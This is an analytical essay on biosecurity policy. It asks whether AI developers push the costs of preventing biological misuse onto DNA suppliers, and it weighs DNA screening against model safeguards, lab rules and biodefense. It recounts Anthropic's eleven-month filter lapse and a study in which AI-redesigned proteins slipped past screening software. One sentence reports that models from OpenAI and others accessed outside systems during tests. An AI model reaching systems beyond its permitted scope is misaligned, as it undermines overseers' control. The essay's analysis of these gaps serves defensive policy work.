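### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem. The Next Web took these figures from a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026.

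Anthropic then used one of its models to search the conversations for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these. All but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the failure increased real-world risk, but admits it may have similar problems it doesn't know about.

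The episode is some evidence for the incentives version of the objection. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and by Anthropic's account many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 covers. At $14.04 each, IFP's figure for checking a DNA customer with a human reviewer, 50,000 basic checks would cost about $700,000. Detecting a contractor with bad intentions takes more than confirming an identity, so the real cost would be higher, but probably still small for a company of Anthropic's size.

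Carelessness could explain the failure, but a company can also lose track of a setting while trying hard to be safe. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, saying it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. The Next Web's reporter noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Judging developers by their published failures would therefore penalize the company that disclosed the most.

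### Voluntary measures and legal duties

Most of the spending described so far is voluntary, at least in the United States. In agreements such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers have promised to reduce biological risks. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, think the companies were probably motivated by both genuine concern and fear of lawsuits. They also write that major laboratories have been backing away from safety commitments, and that published tests focus on pandemics and neglect chemical weapons and explosives.

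California was the first American state to turn some of these promises into legal duties. SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt and publish safety protocols against major harm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*. It also requires large developers to report safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Fortune (2025) that it focused on transparency instead of liability, unlike his failed bill from the year before.

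A transparency law makes it harder for a company to drop a safeguard quietly. But California's SB 53 largely leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so it does not set a minimum for biosecurity spending. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also mainly covers safety protocols and incident reports. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups a recent Illinois bill, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as steps toward a common national baseline.

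The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers. Those that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test for serious risks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can't meet these duties just by publishing a document. In September 2026, however, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* said that Brussels had just agreed to scale back a similar set of rules.

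Many developers of biological AI fall outside this kind of law because the American rules in particular cover only models that take enormous computing power to train. Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data to design proteins or genetic sequences, and most are much smaller. Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that only 3 percent of them had any safety measures in 2025, and that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience classed 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source. The makers of most biological design tools, many of which are universities, spend little or nothing on safeguards, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI spends.

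### Money for other people's defenses

The June letter asked Congress only for DNA screening and record-keeping. Anthropic's framework, published the same month, went much further. Besides the duties for AI developers, Anthropic wants governments to require screening, extend enforceable laboratory safety standards to privately funded research, and vet the people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. It also asks governments to pay for disease surveillance, stockpiles of respirators, antiviral drugs and the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

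The broad version of the objection is therefore right that Anthropic has publicly requested measures whose costs would fall on DNA suppliers, biologists and taxpayers. Anthropic did not ask for a ban on gain-of-function research. But if a government extended laboratory rules to private companies on Anthropic's advice, biologists at those companies could fairly hold Anthropic partly responsible for the extra work.

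Anthropic doesn't say how much AI developers should contribute to these defenses. It asks governments to fund partnerships between AI developers and biodefense research institutions, which could even bring developers public money. It suggests a common industry fund, but only to pay the independent evaluators who would check developers' models. Anthropic argues that many of these defenses would be worth having however AI develops, but that argument doesn't cover any extra defenses needed because of AI.

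OpenAI has invested in companies that work on biological defense. In late 2025 it led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which develops medical defenses against biological threats that AI might make possible. It also joined a $30 million round for Valthos, which makes software to identify and respond to such threats.

OpenAI will make money on these investments if the companies do well. Their customers would probably include the governments that AI developers are urging to spend more on biodefense. An investment can still help, because a start-up needs capital whatever its investors' motives. But OpenAI bears the cost of defense only if the start-up fails to earn the money back.

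In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Money from that commitment could count as a contribution from the AI industry if the foundation spent it on DNA screening, disease surveillance or vaccines. The total alone doesn't measure that contribution, because research on curing common diseases would not reduce a DNA supplier's costs.

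### Have developers offered screening instead of model rules?

According to the displacement version of the objection, screening will replace rules on AI models. The clearest proof would be a lobbying document in which a company offered to support screening if lawmakers dropped planned duties for developers, but no such document appears to be public. A company could still have made this offer privately, since much lobbying is private, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly asked for binding rules on themselves.

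The proposal closest to a trade came from a university rather than an AI company. In October 2025, Hopkins and colleagues asked the White House to issue its new DNA screening framework, partly to assure leading AI laboratories that someone was dealing with "downstream biological risks". They also wanted to protect AI developers from some lawsuits and to have federal law override a narrow set of state AI laws, including those on biosecurity. To get the legal protection, developers would have to meet federal standards for biological testing and safeguards for their models. DNA screening alone would not be enough.

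Anthropic's record is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI companies shift costs onto others. When Newsom signed SB 53, Axios reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to have publicly supported the bill. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic asks for both rules on models and DNA screening, and describes screening and the other outside defenses as a complement to developers' own duties. It wants large developers to publish risk reports every six months, pay outside evaluators to check them, and face fines that rise with their worldwide revenue. It also lists ways a government agency could stop the release of a dangerous model, but leaves the choice among them to lawmakers. It opposes letting federal law override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures it proposes.

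OpenAI's position has changed more. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules on the most capable models and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, which seems to conflict with the Axios report unless the support came after the bill had passed.

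In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills. One, AB 1864, would bar the sale of synthesis machines in the state unless the manufacturer follows the 2024 federal screening framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026). It would also require DNA suppliers to follow federal screening standards. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and the fourth bill would protect young people who use companion chatbots. OpenAI's support for bills on AI auditing as well as AB 1864 counts against the view that its proposals shift costs onto others.

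OpenAI gave up fairly little by endorsing the bills, however. All four had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature, so OpenAI's support came too late to influence a vote. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The company had other reasons to look responsible that month. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and other developers had accessed outside systems during tests, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

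Lehane wants the national rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories and to exempt start-ups, which would put the cost on OpenAI and its largest competitors. This weakens Nair's (2026) argument, in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, that OpenAI is building a regulatory system that favors established companies. The argument would be stronger if Congress later extended the rules to smaller developers.

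Lawmakers' actions are a better test than companies' statements. The California legislature passed a DNA screening bill and two bills on the independent assessment of AI in the same session, so taking up screening evidently did not end its interest in regulating AI. Newsom then signed a series of AI safety bills backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a summary of reports by Politico and others. Congress could still act differently, since it has passed neither a screening mandate nor a national law on AI models.

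The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Leaders from all three companies signed the June letter on DNA screening, but none of the companies had publicly backed SB 53 when it became law nine months earlier. This is consistent with displacement, but also with favoring federal rules or disliking that particular bill. The companies could settle the question by supporting a specific bill that puts duties on their own models while lawmakers are still considering it.

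## Is DNA synthesis the most effective place to stop an attack?

However much AI developers spend on their own models, defenders of their proposals can point out that a check on DNA orders applies to every buyer. A supplier that finds a sequence of concern can refuse the order whether the customer planned the work with a filtered American model, an open-weight model, a foreign model or a textbook. If that makes screening much more effective than the alternatives, it may be worth having even if the wrong people pay for it.

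The June letter's signatories make a slightly weaker claim. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they call screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available. This claim is easier to defend, and it allows that other measures may be just as good.

### Why DNA orders are a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that most routes to a harm must pass through and where someone can stop it. The Sentinel Bio staff who wrote the IFP guide spent several months with outside researchers comparing synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where governments could intervene, such as pipettes and biosafety cabinets, and found none of them as promising.

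Their main reason is that almost anyone who wants to engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needs synthetic DNA. Many other supplies matter only for certain pathogens, so an attacker who couldn't get them could choose a different one. Others are easy to replace. Hobbyists already make their own growth medium for bacteria, so restricting its sale would achieve little.

A DNA order also reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes does. The supplier learns who the customer is and exactly which DNA sequence they want, so it can tell a piece of the smallpox genome from the gene for a fluorescent protein.

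The last reason is that long, accurate DNA is difficult to make, so few companies sell it. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, of which 25 percent are in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the European Union. These three could therefore regulate about 70 percent of suppliers, which would be impossible if thousands of firms made the product.

The argument for stopping attacks at DNA synthesis depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to find a substitute. The same test applies to AI models.

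### Defenses outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for acting outside the model. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Their simplest example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees. To prevent all such emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any email. Filtering incoming mail and blocking known malicious sites works better, and companies have done both for decades.

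Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biology. An attacker would have to obtain materials, keep cells alive and spread the finished weapon, and most of their questions would be about general biology. A model that could never help such a person would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mainly be at the places where attackers use a model's answers. They don't mention DNA suppliers, but a supplier is one such place. Kapoor later signed the June letter.

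The essay dates from March 2024, when Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicized it, and later evidence has weakened one of its claims. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information a bioterrorist needs was readily available on the internet. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet, so being able to find information evidently doesn't mean being able to use it.

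Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context has held up better. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions in Fable 5 was close to what they would have predicted. But Anthropic soon narrowed the block, so developers have options between refusing everything and refusing nothing.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Even critics of rules on models can accept this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of these criticisms compelling, including those by Narayanan and Kapoor, but does not try to settle the dispute.

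Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see one advantage in models that users can reach only through the developer. The developer can spot a pattern across hundreds of a user's past questions, which is much easier than judging each question as it arrives. This could warn the developer months before the user orders any DNA. A DNA supplier sees only the order, which comes near the end of the planning.

They are two of the best-known advocates of moving defenses outside the model, but they also write that these defenses impose a great cost on the rest of society and that developers should morally bear some of it.

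### The problem of open-weight models

Open-weight models make the case for screening much stronger, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models where developers can't monitor their use.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. ChinaTalk's 2026 essay reports that leading Chinese models are comparable with the best Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that could be used for harm, and that their safeguards are significantly less effective. Many of these models are open-weight. The essay gives no scores, and a good test result doesn't prove that a model can guide someone through laboratory work. But if the comparison is roughly right, an attacker whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can use a Chinese model instead.

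Safeguards on closed models can still delay attackers. If open-weight developers take nine months to match a new closed model, its safeguards keep most attackers from getting that level of help for nine months, which is useful if governments put screening in place in that time. If the open models catch up in one month, the safeguards are far less useful. The delay happens only once for each level of ability, because nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

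The lag between open-weight models and the best models matters more now that Anthropic can no longer give the assurance it gave about its 2025 models. Biosecurity specialists would worry more about an open-weight model that matched this year's best model than about one that matched last year's.

Screening doesn't depend on the lag, because an attacker with the best open-weight model still has to get the DNA from somewhere.

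### Two layers of defense

Imagine 100 attempts to build a biological weapon, with numbers invented to compare DNA screening with model safeguards. Forty attempts rely on a model with safeguards, which stop 80 percent of them, or 32. Seventy need ordered DNA, and screening by every supplier stops 90 percent of those, or 63.

To combine the two, assume that they are independent, so that an attacker who relies on a safeguarded model is neither more nor less likely than anyone else to need ordered DNA. Safeguards let 68 percent of attempts through, and screening lets 37 percent through. The share that gets past both is:

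0.68 × 0.37 ≈ 0.25

Together, the two defenses stop about 75 attempts. Adding screening to safeguards stops 43 more, and adding safeguards to screening stops 12 more. On these numbers, a government that could have only one should choose screening. A government that already had screening should still want the safeguards, because 12 attempts at a biological weapon are a lot to let through.

But real attackers probably don't divide so evenly. Beginners may depend on both chatbots and DNA suppliers, while an experienced microbiologist may need neither. If all 40 attempts that rely on a safeguarded model also need ordered DNA, the two defenses mostly stop the same attempts. Together they stop 66, only 3 more than screening alone, and even perfect safeguards would raise the total only to 67. If only 10 attempts depend on both, the fewest possible, the two defenses stop 88.

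The value of safeguards therefore depends heavily on whether they stop people DNA suppliers would fail to catch. Nobody seems to have published evidence on this.

The example also assumes that an attacker who is stopped gives up. If half of the attackers refused by suppliers found another way to get what they need, screening alone would stop about 32 attempts instead of 63, as many as safeguards stop. If half of those refused by a chatbot turned to an open-weight model, safeguards would stop only 16. The case for screening over safeguards therefore rests partly on the belief that doing without synthetic DNA is harder than downloading another model. That belief seems reasonable for most attackers, but it is a judgment about their options, which change as the technology does.

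### When only some suppliers screen

All the figures so far assumed that every supplier screens. ChinaTalk's writer says, without naming a source, that companies with roughly 80 percent of global synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. A mandate could still add a lot of protection, because an attacker who needs one order cares how many companies might fill it, and capacity is a poor guide to that number. If 40 large companies out of 200 held 80 percent of the capacity and all of them screened, the other 160 could still be shipping orders unchecked.

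IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80 percent of companies to screen, which is probably much harder to reach than 80 percent of capacity. ChinaTalk's writer suggests that the share of orders may be a more accurate measure than the share of companies, because many small companies can distort a count. That is right for measuring how much ordinary trade a rule covers, but the small companies matter most when measuring protection against someone looking for a careless supplier.

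The following table shows how often screening would stop an attacker who has to order DNA, if each supplier that screens catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. The attacker either picks suppliers at random or knows which ones don't screen.

| Companies that screen | One try at random | Up to three tries at random | Attacker knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | Less than 1% | 0% |
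| 50% | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% | 90% (one try) |

An attacker who tries three suppliers is stopped only if all three refuse. If half of companies screen, each try has a 45 percent chance of refusal, so the chance of three refusals is about 9 percent (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45). Raising coverage from 20 to 50 percent therefore adds little protection against a persistent attacker, and most of the benefit comes from raising it above 50 percent.

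IFP's writers found a similar pattern in a more detailed model they built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, may find a supplier that doesn't screen, and may try again after a refusal unless the police step in. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent made almost no difference, but protection improved rapidly once coverage passed 50 or 60 percent. The writers chose 80 percent as an ambitious target and say it isn't a threshold.

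IFP's writers and Gammack seem to disagree about the companies that would remain. Gammack writes that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work, while IFP's writers think this "weakest-link" view is mistaken. The table suggests that Gammack is right about an attacker who knows which company is careless, and that IFP's writers are right about an attacker who has to guess and so faces a real risk of refusal.

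Reporting refused orders makes it riskier for an attacker to guess which suppliers don't screen. In the table, an attacker with three tries fails 37 percent of the time when 80 percent of companies screen. If each refusal also had an even chance of ending the attacker's plans, because the supplier reported it and the police acted, the figure would rise to 58 percent. A rule that let suppliers refuse orders without reporting them would lose much of this benefit.

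IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had the transmitter. The comparison is a good argument for keeping secret who screens, but it probably overstates how well partial coverage would work. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, but someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful purchase.

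A national mandate would also ease the conflict between telling grantees which suppliers are certified and keeping attackers unsure which suppliers screen. If all suppliers in a country had to screen, grantees could buy from any of them, and an attacker would have to assume that any of them might refuse an order.

### How well suppliers detect dangerous orders

The best recent measurements come from NIST, which began monthly tests in August 2025. Each test contains 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should be flagged, 200 are harmless and 600 are ungraded, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Suppliers mark each sequence and return their answers, which NIST receives without names.

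As of July 2026, the median supplier flagged 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences, or about 193 out of 200, and the median overall accuracy was 97.88 percent. To pass, a supplier must flag more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and have an overall accuracy above 75 percent. These thresholds show that NIST cares far more about missed threats than about false alarms. If NIST calculates accuracy over the 400 graded sequences, a supplier that flagged every dangerous one could also flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Customers would bear most of the cost of those mistakes.

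Screening software also did well in an earlier comparison. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing* that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and was more than 97 percent accurate. The tools disagreed largely because their makers had defined a sequence of concern differently or used different methods. A common government list would remove some of those disagreements.

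These results are better evidence about screening software than about security. A supplier that doesn't screen has no reason to take NIST's test, so the median comes from companies that already make some effort. NIST built its original benchmark from stretches of 200 base pairs and is still preparing a version for the 50-nucleotide threshold in the November policy. And flagging an order only helps if someone at the company then makes a good decision about the customer.

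NIST saw some of those decisions in 2025, when it ordered DNA containing fragments of viral genomes for its own reference materials. It placed twelve orders with various suppliers, and in nine cases the supplier asked questions before providing the DNA. In the other three it did not, either because it didn't screen, because it judged the sequences safe, or because it recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Only the first explanation would clearly be a failure, so the exercise shows how much suppliers' procedures differ but doesn't prove that any particular company was careless.

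Other tests have had worse results. IFP's writers cite a 2025 study which suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though they say its methods drew heated debate. They also say that an unpublished study they worked on, and evidence they reviewed from two more, confirm the general problem. Such studies are kept private for good reason, since the details would help an attacker choose a supplier. But outsiders then have to trust a summary from people who fund screening projects and want a mandate.

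The two kinds of evidence are compatible because suppliers can have access to good software and still not use it. Mandatory screening and NIST's planned tests of suppliers are meant to address this problem.

### Proteins redesigned with AI

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used AI design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern, then ran computer tests to see whether the screening tools that DNA suppliers use would catch them (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *The Paraphrase Project*). The tools did not consistently catch the more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

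The researchers and four DNA suppliers developed fixes that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein. The updated software still missed a small fraction.

A protein that escapes detection is dangerous only if it still works. NIST tested this with Microsoft and Twist, using safe proteins in place of dangerous ones. AI tools produced versions with a similar predicted structure, but these did not necessarily still work. An attacker who disguised a protein this way could easily end up with something useless.

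IFP's writers therefore don't consider AI-assisted evasion the most urgent problem, since an attacker has little need to evade screening while many suppliers don't screen at all. But they expect AI to reduce the margin of safety. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening based on lists of known threats will likely fail over time to detect AI-generated agents, and recommends software that uses AI to recognize new ones.

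In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, at least one outside expert was glad that researchers had found the weakness early. Predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous will be harder, according to the same comments. A supplier can't compare an order with a threat that nobody has described.

NIST can at least track how fast the problem is growing. With two partners, it recently measured the activity of about 40,000 AI-generated enzyme variants in just over two months. If it repeats such tests with newer design tools, officials could see when redesigned proteins begin to work reliably and tighten screening standards in time.

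### Gaps in screening, and the case for layers

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the November policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. In 王's account of the *Science* report, she points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. The policy also applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop synthesizers already in use.

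Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy because it will make DNA harder to misuse, but he regrets that it binds only researchers with federal funding. He also finds some of its key terms vague and thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap. The funding limit is the most serious of these problems for the chokepoint argument, because somebody planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant. The policy therefore directly restricts the buyers who pose the least risk. It would stop an attacker mainly if suppliers that screen in order to sell to grantees decide to screen all their customers, as Esvelt hopes.

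Some suppliers will probably do so, because running two separate procedures would be awkward. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to accept the cost. The Senate bill would close this gap, but not the routes Gronvall has in mind.

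Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio made a more surprising admission, since their organization has spent years promoting screening and had a strong incentive to play down its weaknesses. On November 6, 2026, the day after the White House issued the policy, they wrote that new techniques for assembling DNA mean screening gene-length orders is not enough on its own. AI agents may also make many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They still expect screening to work if it extends to shorter pieces of DNA and to benchtop synthesizers. But they accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it a lower priority.

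Extending the checks would also increase the costs. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make short pieces of DNA as make gene-length ones. Short pieces carry less information, so it is harder to tell whether they are dangerous. One existing tool can screen pieces as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, according to IFP, but detecting split orders would still require companies to share information. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop synthesizers necessary for success, but as of November they knew of nobody working on it full-time.

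Supporters of screening answer these objections by proposing several layers of defense, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. IFP accepts that some risk would remain even if 80 or 90 percent of suppliers screened. It wants further controls on biological AI models, collections of live pathogens, contract research firms and automated laboratories, along with better detection and treatment of disease. Gronvall would probably support most of these measures.

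This answer is a convincing defense of screening, because the example of the two layers shows how much an imperfect defense can add. But the answer also weakens the argument for asking only suppliers to act. If safety depends on several layers, model safeguards are one of them, and developers can't use DNA suppliers' screening as a reason to do less.

Developers can also help to strengthen the other layers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists ways to do this, such as sharing information, supporting defensive research and setting up early-warning systems. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one such tool, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which adds a watermark to AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. Software can detect this hidden mark, which could give suppliers more confidence about where a design came from. SynthID Bio is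 still a proof of concept and would only cover designs from tools that add the mark, but it is an example of an AI company paying to develop a defense that partly benefits suppliers.

### Do laboratory controls and biodefense work as well?

The case for laboratory controls depends on which kind a government adopts. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research requires a review before the government funds a project, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The review could prevent an accident in a funded laboratory, or stop a scientist from creating a pathogen that somebody else later steals. It would do very little against a lone attacker, who wouldn't apply for a grant or submit a plan to a review board.

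RAND attributed about half of the risk in its European model to accidents, so research rules could save many lives without stopping any attacks. In that case, a government should defend the rules as accident prevention. The claim that screening is an especially good way to stop attacks doesn't support them.

IFP found that controls on live pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint, because a person who already has a pathogen has less need to build one from synthetic DNA. A rule on who may obtain, store and ship live pathogens would therefore cover part of what DNA screening misses. It would also put new costs on laboratories, culture collections and the scientists who use them. If AI companies asked for such a rule, critics could again object that they were shifting costs onto others.

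Laboratory rules can depend on fixed categories, a weakness they share with screening. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, gives the example of synthetic cells. Some are mixtures of chemicals that can't reproduce, while others contain a genome, and neither a list of organisms nor a list of sequences covers the whole range well. Tucholski would prefer oversight that considers what a system can do and where people will use it. Rules based on function are harder to evade, but they are also harder to follow. The July policy moves in that direction by considering the possible consequences of the work, but scientists complained that its categories were too broad.

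Most biodefense limits the damage after an attack has begun. Its advantage is that it can help no matter how the attacker got the pathogen. In the example of 100 attempts, about 25 got past both safeguards and screening. If biodefense halved the harm from each of those, it would do roughly as much good as stopping 12 more attempts, which is how many extra attempts were stopped by adding safeguards to screening.

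But biodefense is slow to build and distribute. IFP regards vaccines, drugs and protective equipment as the long-term solution, and screening as a way to gain time until they are ready. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though that rollout was the fastest in history. IFP expects that if an attack came soon, governments would again rely on lockdowns while people waited for vaccines.

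Screening is probably the better way to prevent an attack in the next few years, and it is much cheaper than preparing a whole health system. Biodefense is probably more effective over decades, particularly if new technology makes it easier for attackers to do without synthetic DNA. It also helps with every natural outbreak, which screening can't prevent.

### Measurement or expert judgment?

Nobody has measured whether DNA screening is the most effective place to stop a biological attack. There is no known attack using synthetic DNA, so researchers can't compare the number of attacks with and without screening. NIST's figures show how often suppliers recognize certain sequences in a test, and the October 2025 study shows how one kind of disguise affected screening software. Researchers can't tell from either how many attackers would order DNA, how many would give up after a refusal, or how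 many would find another route.

The ranking is an expert judgment. IFP's guide gives sensible reasons for preferring synthetic DNA to more than 200 alternatives, but it doesn't publish scores for them, and the ones it names are mostly laboratory supplies and equipment. It reports no direct comparison with safeguards on general-purpose AI models, the comparison most relevant to the objection to the companies' proposals. Wormuth's description of mandatory screening as a "practical, effective solution" is also an expert judgment.

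The cost-benefit models also rely on such judgments. RAND puts the share of attacks that a European mandate would stop at 35 percent, well below the 63 percent in the invented example and close to the 32 percent that safeguards stopped there. The British cost-benefit estimate suggests only that screening is worth its cost, which could also be true of many less effective measures.

Researchers could get closer to a real measurement by giving teams of mock attackers a harmless target, varying which defenses each team faced, and recording where the teams failed. Hong and colleagues' trial did part of this for AI, but its participants never had to get an order past a supplier. A trial that included both AI safeguards and supplier screening would show whether they stop the same people.

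So far, the evidence supports the letter's wording better than the stronger claim. Screening is very likely among the most effective ways to prevent an attack if nearly all suppliers do it and regulators keep the software up to date. Its advantage over model safeguards is clearest where open-weight models are capable and synthetic DNA is hard to replace, and both conditions could change within a few years.

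## Who should pay, and how could AI developers be charged?

DNA suppliers may be the right companies to check orders, but that doesn't mean they should pay for the checks. American law has treated the costs of similar duties differently. Banks have to verify their customers and report suspicious transactions at their own expense. But when Congress made telephone companies redesign their networks in 1994 so that police could still carry out wiretaps, it authorized $500 million to reimburse them for changing older equipment.

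People on both sides of the dispute about AI companies' proposals tend to confuse who should act with who should pay. Critics say that suppliers shouldn't have to pay, and defenders answer that suppliers are best placed to act. Both can be true. Economists and lawyers have studied these questions for more than sixty years, mostly in relation to factories, road accidents and fraud, and much of what they concluded applies to synthetic DNA.

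### The polluter-pays principle

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972. Under the original version, if a government orders a factory to control its pollution, the factory should pay for the equipment and reflect the cost in its prices. Governments should not subsidize the factory in ways that distort trade, because it could then undersell one that had paid for its own equipment. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments endorsed a broader version, in which the polluter should in principle bear the cost of the pollution itself.

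The 1972 version gives critics of the AI companies little support. DNA is the supplier's product, so the supplier would pay for screening it and pass the cost on to buyers. A developer would pay for the filters on its own model, and neither would owe the other anything. The Rio version does support the critics' objection, because a developer whose model adds to the danger would owe something for the added danger, even if the best defense is in someone else's business.

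An attacker is the most obvious polluter, but no attacker could pay for an epidemic. That leaves the companies whose products the attacker used, including suppliers. Gammack complains that careful screening can cost a supplier revenue, which also means that suppliers profit from selling without it. Applying the polluter-pays principle evenly therefore requires charging both AI developers and suppliers.

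The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a factory pollutes in its ordinary business, while a developer or supplier contributes to an attack only if somebody commits a crime with its product. Congress has sometimes chosen not to make companies in that position pay. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* discusses the 2005 law that protects gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their guns. Weil thinks AI is different because nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are building safeguards to separate good uses from bad ones. DNA suppliers can do this more easily, since they can refuse individual orders.

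### Coase and harms with several causes

Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), argued against the assumption that whoever causes a harm should pay for it. He cited an English court case in which a confectioner had used noisy machinery in his kitchen for many years. A doctor next door then built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and sued over the noise. The machinery harmed the doctor only because he had built there, and silencing it would harm the confectioner. Coase called the problem reciprocal and thought courts should ask which arrangement would produce the most value overall.

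An attack that uses both a chatbot and mail-order DNA also has more than one cause, since it would not happen if the attacker, the instructions or the material were missing. A critic can truthfully say that AI contributed to it, and a developer can say the same of the DNA supplier, but on Coase's reasoning, showing that someone contributed is not enough to decide who should pay.

His argument also shows why the duty to act can be separate from the duty to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers could prevent a certain risk by spending $5 million on screening, while developers would have to spend $20 million on their models to prevent it. If the law made developers responsible for the harm, they would rather pay suppliers, say, $8 million to screen than spend $20 million on their models. If the law made suppliers responsible, they would screen and bear the $5 million. Suppliers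 do the screening either way, and the law only determines whether they end up $3 million better off or $5 million worse off.

That result depends on companies being able to make a deal cheaply, and Coase insisted that real bargaining is often expensive. Developers would have to negotiate with roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA around the world and check that each one kept its promise. If they gave up on a deal, they would spend $20 million on something that suppliers could have done for $5 million. A legislature can avoid this waste by ordering suppliers to screen and deciding separately who will reimburse them. Coase's argument therefore supports the AI companies' reply that suppliers should do the screening, but not any claim that suppliers should also pay for it.

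### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. That party would then have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Defenders of mandatory screening can use Calabresi's test, which places the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, to justify making suppliers act. But the test supports duties for AI developers as well. A supplier sees only the order and a developer sees only the customer's questions to its model, so each can avoid its own part of the problem most cheaply. Charging for harm works only on people who respond to the prospect of paying, so the test doesn't help with attackers, even though they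 could avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking.

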